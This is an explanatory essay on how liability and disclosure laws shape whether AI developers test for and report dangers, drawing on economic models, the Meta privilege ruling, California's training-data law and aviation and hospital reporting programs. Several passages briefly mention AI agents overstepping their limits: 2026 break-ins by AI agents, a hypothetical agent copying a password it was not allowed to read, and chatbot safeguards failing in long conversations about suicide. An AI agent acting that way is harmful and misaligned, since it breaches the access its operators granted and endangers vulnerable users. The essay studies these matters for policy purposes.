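An AI developer can often decide whether to learn of a danger, whereas the hospitals that began telling patients about medical errors already knew about those errors. A developer that must publish a bad test result, or expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read it to a jury, has a reason not to run the test. If a disclosure law deterred enough companies from testing, the public would know less than before.

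### When a test pays

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modeled this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each company in their model sells a product without knowing how much harm to expect from it. It can pay to find out, at a cost that varies by company. Buyers know how dangerous such products are in general but can't see whether a particular company has run a test.

A simple version assumes that all buyers are alike and that the product costs nothing to make. The product is worth 100 to a buyer and is equally likely to carry expected harm of 60 or zero. If nobody has tested it and the company isn't liable for injuries, buyers expect harm of 30 and pay 70.

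If the law requires companies to publish whatever they find, a tested product sells for either 100 or 40, depending on the result. The average is 70, the same as the price without a test, so on average a company loses whatever it spends on testing.

If companies may withhold test results, one that gets a good result publishes it and charges 100. One that gets a bad result stays silent, and buyers can't tell it from a company that never tested. Buyers know that some silent companies are withholding bad results, so they pay less than 70 for any product without a published result. Suppose half of the companies can test for 5 per unit and the others would have to spend 50. If only the first half test, then of every 100 companies, 25 publish good results, 25 withhold bad ones and 50 have no results. The 75 products without published results carry an average harm of (25 × 60 + 50 × 30) ÷ 75 = 40,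 so they sell for 60. A company that tests receives 100 or 60, an average of 80, while one that doesn't test receives 60. Testing is therefore worth 20 per unit to a company, which is more than the 5 it costs the first half and less than the 50 it would cost the others.

Under strict liability, the company compensates anyone the product hurts. Buyers pay 100 whatever the test found, so disclosure no longer affects the price.

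| Rule | Not tested | Good result | Bad result | Average after testing | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, results must be published | 70 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| No liability, silence allowed | 60 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Strict liability, either disclosure rule | 70 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 0 |

The amounts are what the company keeps per unit after compensating victims and before paying for the test.

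In this model, a negligence rule gives the same results as no liability. Companies take exactly the care that courts demand, so they never owe damages, and buyers bear whatever harm remains. In real cases, courts' demands are hard to predict. The model also leaves out the possibility that a plaintiff may use the test result itself as evidence.

The simple version also exaggerates how much a duty to publish reduces a test's value to the company. In that version, every buyer would take even the dangerous product at a price of 40, so a test changes what buyers pay but not whether they buy. In the full model, buyers differ in how much they value the product, and a company that knows the danger can choose a better price. A test is therefore still worth something to the company even if it must publish the result, though less than if it could stay silent.

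Polinsky and Shavell showed with two numerical examples that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In one, no company tests its product if it must publish the results, while half test if they may stay silent. Allowing silence leaves society about 8 percent better off, because more buyers learn that a safe product is safe. In the other example, the same companies test under both rules. Allowing silence leaves society about 11 percent worse off, because some people buy products whose makers know they are dangerous.

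The case against mandatory disclosure depends on the duty changing which companies run tests. That seems unlikely for many tests of frontier models, since developers need to know what their models can do to sell them. It is more plausible for tests that could only reveal problems, such as a test of whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations about suicide.

The effect of a disclosure duty on testing also depends on whether the company can fix what it finds. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company has chosen its precautions before it tests. Suppose instead that a test shows the company how to remove the danger for 20 per unit. A tested product then brings in 100 if it is safe, or 80 after paying for the fix. The average is 90, compared with 70 for an untested product, so a test that costs 5 is worth running even if the company must publish the result. AI developers can often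 respond to a bad result by adding a filter or retraining the model. A disclosure duty should discourage testing most where they have no good remedy, and the public has particular reason to want to know about those dangers.

The model also assumes that buyers suffer the harm. A business may be willing to pay just as much for an AI agent that could hack a stranger, so the developer might lose few sales by publishing that risk. The developer would worry more about lawsuits and regulators. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* presents another model, in which the choice between mandating disclosure and relying on liability likewise depends partly on how much of a customer's harm the company has to pay for.

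### A duty to test

A legislature can require companies to test as well as to report. In the example, a company under both duties still receives 70 on average, but it can no longer avoid spending 5 on the test. A testing duty would reveal the danger even if the law allowed silence, because buyers who knew that every company had tested would treat silence as a bad result and pay only 40.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too. They doubt that it can regulate testing that well, because regulators don't know enough about what to look for. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

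A law that requires companies to disclose safety data but not to produce it can leave the government with little information. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical in the United States had to give the government the safety data it had, but generally did not have to test the chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of the notices for new chemicals included health or safety test data. Companies may have skipped tests more to save money than to avoid discovering dangers. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and the Environmental Protection Agency must now reach a decision on the safety of each new chemical before a company can make it.

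Among the AI laws, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty to test. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, as part of this evaluation.

California, New York and Illinois impose a weaker duty. A large developer must follow its own framework, so it can't skip assessment altogether, but it decides which tests to run and how hard its staff try to bring out a dangerous ability. If it fears a particular result, it can write a framework that omits the test likely to produce it.

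This discretion makes it somewhat easier for developers to conceal bad results, as the existence of untested products does for firms in the model. If a transparency report doesn't mention whether a model can help sabotage a water system, readers can't tell whether the developer never tested for this or ran a test outside its framework and left out a bad result. A modest amendment would reduce this ambiguity by having the state publish a list of dangers and requiring each developer to state whether it had tested for each one, when, and with how much effort. An auditor could check those answers against the company's records without judging whether the model was safe.

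Negligence law already works as a loose duty to test, because a company can be liable for failing to warn of dangers it should have known about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. A developer that avoids a test can therefore still be sued. But the plaintiff must then show what the missing test would have found, which is much harder than citing a result from the company's files.

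### What lawyers tell researchers

The best evidence that fear of liability can change research comes from Meta. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four internal documents from 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced coordinated lawsuits over harm to teenagers. In two of them, researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to remove parts of a study. Those parts showed that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, and government enforcers might have used them. A third document described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

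Communications with lawyers are normally privileged, but the judge ordered Meta to hand these over. The judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

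Other judges have been more cautious. Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that a federal judge in California declined to lift the privilege from some Meta documents about its research on young users. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused in July 2026 to overturn Judge Williams's order, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error.

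By the judge's account, Meta's lawyers were worried about lawsuits and investigations, not about a duty to publish. Lawsuits can therefore discourage research too, and people who prefer them to reporting laws have to account for that. Such legal advice can also easily stay hidden. Meta claimed privilege over the four documents only after it had given them to the District during discovery and the District had pointed out that they might contain legal advice.

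Lawyers have a similar influence on investigations of cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others. After an attack, a company often has its law firm hire the investigators, because this makes it easier to keep their findings from plaintiffs. The lawyers often tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and limit who in the company hears the conclusions. Increasingly, they ask the investigators not to write a final report, so the engineers who have to prevent further attacks may never read an account of what happened.

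According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers told researchers that even before anything had gone wrong, they tried to prevent risk assessments that flagged glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels.

Interviews can establish that these practices exist and why, but not how much they weaken security. The practices are still a close precedent for AI, because the main incidents of 2026 were break-ins by AI agents, and a developer facing such an incident has the same reasons to let its lawyers run the investigation. A plaintiff would ask about the subjects that OpenAI kept out of METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for excluding them.

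### Thin reports about training data

California's AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging, gives the first evidence of how AI developers write a required report when its contents could help someone sue them. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that full compliance can be irrational, because a detailed list of datasets could support lawsuits by authors or by people whose personal data the company used, while hiding the list costs little by comparison. They expect the state to enforce the law through its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can award up to $150,000 per work for willful copyright infringement, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

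Most of the first reports gave little detail. OpenAI posted a short document that listed broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic in the statute. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three reports was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped well short of describing particular datasets.

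This fits the theory that lawsuits discourage candor, but it doesn't prove it. The statute requires only a "high-level summary", a phrase lawmakers substituted for "a description" after industry objected. Companies also want to keep their data sources from rivals. And Google stated that its datasets may include copyrighted material, an admission that a company mainly worried about copyright suits might have avoided.

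Firms can also respond to disclosure duties with vague wording, as Google does when it says its data "may include" copyrighted or personal material. This is safe for the company, but a particular author can't learn from it whether their work was used. Shen and colleagues compare this kind of evasion to food labels. After American law required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly warn of every possible danger for every model.

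The thin reports under AB 2013 also show only that companies may write less, which leaves open whether they investigate less. A developer has to gather data to train a model, so it will know a good deal about its datasets whatever the law requires. But it can avoid knowing whether the model helps with biological weapons by not testing for it. Researchers could look for a drop in investigation by comparing the dangers that developers tested for before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. They would need access to internal records, because a test that disappeared from a public report might still have taken place.

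### Warnings that also inform rivals

Competition gives a developer another reason to keep quiet about a danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can patch the weakness. But a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely. In the model, the laboratories whose lead is most valuable stay silent most often, because they lose the most when a rival speeds up.

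In Ding's main numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with such a finding publish it, compared with 28 percent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of the warnings. A larger reward for reporting raises the publication rates to 33 and 50 percent, but the rival then always speeds up, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could issue a warning.

A confidential channel to defenders works better in the example. When laboratories can choose between warning the public and telling defenders privately, between 31 and 33 percent of both kinds report. The rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as before. These figures depend on numbers Ding chose for illustration and on the assumption that confidential reports never leak. The model starts after the laboratory has made its discovery,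 so it doesn't establish whether confidentiality would lead to more testing. The results suggest that reporting privately to people who can act may sometimes be safer than publishing.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has relied on confidential reports since the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

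The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts, who may call the person with questions, remove identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database. The program has collected more than two million reports.

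The FAA also gives people a reason to report. It won't fine a pilot or suspend their license for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The promise of confidentiality that encourages this candor also reduces public accountability to some extent. Readers of the database can learn that crews keep misreading a certain instruction, but not which airline employs them. They also can't calculate how often an error happens, because reporting is voluntary and NASA doesn't verify the accounts. Injured passengers lose fairly little, since they can still sue and the reports might not exist without confidentiality.

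A similar program for AI could collect the near misses that the state laws leave out. If an engineer noticed that an agent had copied a password it was not supposed to read, the engineer could tell a neutral body, which could warn other developers within days.

Two differences would make such a program harder to run for AI developers. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a rival might recognize the company from the description of an unusual test. The FAA's promise also mainly protects individuals who made honest mistakes. The public would lose much more than it does under that promise if a developer could report a weakness in its safeguards, leave it in place and escape the penalty. A program for AI developers could avoid this by protecting the employee who reports and leaving the company open to penalties and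 lawsuits.

### Privilege for internal safety reviews

NASA's program doesn't protect an airline's own safety files in court. Airlines also run internal reporting programs, and courts have disagreed about whether crash victims may read those reports. In 1997, a federal court in Florida gave the reports partial protection in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect them in litigation over a crash in Lexington that killed 49 people.

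Congress gave hospitals clearer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a listed patient safety organization, which studies errors from many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis or use it at trial. The act doesn't protect the patient's medical record or other documents the hospital keeps for separate purposes, so the basic facts remain available.

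The patient loses access to the hospital's own explanation of what went wrong, which may be the clearest evidence of negligence, and may have to pay an expert to reconstruct it. The public mainly sees combined data that don't identify hospitals. Florida's voters rejected this kind of secrecy in 2004, when they amended the state constitution to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. Hospitals have since argued in court over how far the federal act limits that right.

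Legal protection also doesn't ensure that people report. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. The data came from October 2008, shortly before the rules for the federal privilege took effect, but nearly every state already protected some internal reviews of medical care. Staff often failed to report an event because they didn't think it was reportable, and a privilege can't change that.

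Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the rules for investigations of cyberattacks. Companies could keep the material from an investigation confidential without running it through a law firm, so that investigators could write full reports and give advice. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis.

A similar privilege for AI developers would need to protect less than the hospital privilege appears to. A patient's chart records an injury whether or not the hospital reviews it, but a developer's test may be the only record that a danger existed before anyone was hurt. If the privilege covered test results, a developer could withhold its worst findings from every plaintiff by calling the test a safety review.

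In the earlier example of the chatbot whose safeguards weakened in long conversations, the law could leave the dated table of failure rates and the list of people who received it open to discovery. It could then treat the engineers' later discussion of why the safeguards failed, and how to repair them, as privileged. The engineers could write frankly about the repair, but the family might be unable to obtain a message explaining how the company could have prevented the death.
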